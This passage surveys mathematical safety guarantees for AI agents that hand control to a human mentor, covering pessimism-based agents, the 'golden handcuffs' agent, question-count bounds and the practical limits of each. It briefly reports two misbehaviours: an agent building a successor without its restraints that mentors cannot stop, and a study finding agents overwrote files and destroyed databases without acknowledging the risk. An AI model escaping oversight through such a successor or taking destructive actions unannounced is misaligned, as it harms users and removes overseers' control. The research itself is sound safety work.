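The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has happened. If the mentor deletes a test database, the guarantee no longer covers the event "a database disappears", though it may still cover "the customer database disappears".

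Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of asking approaches zero, but not how quickly. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually does better than the mentor by choosing the action worth 1 more than half the time, at any level of pessimism. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and that he did not know how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

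### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives rates for a simpler agent. This agent believes that rewards could be as low as some large negative number −L, although the rewards it receives lie between 0 and 1. After a long stretch of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward drops to −1 or below, and also at random times to learn what its mentors know.

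Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, then the agent never causes E before a mentor does. This limit holds with certainty and not just with high probability, but each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L.

A larger L also allows more handovers. With a discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, the expected number of steps that it hands over for safety is at most

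L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ).

For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, L is about a million even if we ignore C. With γ at 0.99 and an initial belief in the true model of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 7 billion steps. The actual number could be far lower, but the proof doesn't rule out an agent that hands over to the mentor throughout its first few billion steps.

The random handovers are easier to predict. With γ again at 0.99, the theorem's schedule would put a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 4% around the trillionth.

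Ebtekar and Cohen list several weaknesses of their agent. No computer can run it exactly. It cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids harmless achievements that no mentor has reached. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor even by taking control of the original agent.

### The number of questions

For their main algorithms, Plaut and colleagues give rates without the constants needed to calculate how many questions the agent asks. They give explicit constants for a different algorithm, which handles one-dimensional situations and a mentor whose action changes only a few times along the line. The algorithm divides the line into short intervals. The agent asks the mentor once in each interval it visits and reuses that answer. After a set number of visits to an interval, the algorithm splits it in half. The agent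 keeps using the answer in the half where it asked, and asks in the other half if it goes there again.

For a mentor with a single threshold, such as the braking rule, on a range of length 1 with L = 1, the algorithm needs at most 100√T questions over T steps to keep regret at or below 1%. Over 10,000 steps, this limit allows a question at every step. It falls to 10% of steps over a million steps and 1% over 100 million.

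More dimensions make this much worse, because the agent needs nearby answers in every direction. In the follow-up paper, the bounds on regret and on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows this factor without constants or logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Factor after a million steps | Steps until the factor is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
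| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent whose situations are all similar would ask its mentor less often. But the limits offer no assurance for a run of a few thousand steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and suggest giving the agent an initial set of recorded answers, which could replace many of its questions.

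Computation is a separate obstacle. The 2024 algorithm's finite list of candidates can contain up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the precision of the approximation. For one-dimensional situations, a million steps and a VC dimension of 10, that is up to about 10⁵⁶ candidates, and the algorithm must keep a weight for each. Computation also limits Cohen and Hutter's agent, which is practical only if its list of world models is very simple.

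### Mentors and similarity in practice

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and so would an agent that copied the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI there.

The difference between the two chances of survival is also uninformative when the mentor is poor. If the mentor has a 1% chance of survival, no agent can be more than one percentage point worse. In the 2025 conference version, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products, which limits the ratio between them. A difference of 0.1 means the agent's chance of survival is about 90% of the mentor's, whether the mentor is good or bad.

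The mentor's task is easier than that of a supervisor who watches and intervenes. As Cohen and Hutter point out, a person may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out. But Plaut and colleagues' theory also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy, which a person might not do after answering thousands of questions. Ebtekar and Cohen note that even a normally careful mentor may have to take over in an unfamiliar and dangerous position created by earlier policies.

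The agent must also know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs exact distances to earlier situations, though it doesn't need to know L or how to describe situations as points in space. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In software, for example, a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from a command that deletes the whole project. A distance based on the text would be tiny, so local generalization would hold only with an enormous L.

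Current agents' own sense of danger is a poor guide to when they should ask a mentor. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also examined unsafe actions, such as overwriting files and destroying databases. It found that 75% of them were irreversible, and that in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk before it acted. An agent that asked its mentor only when it mentioned a risk would have asked about almost none of these actions.
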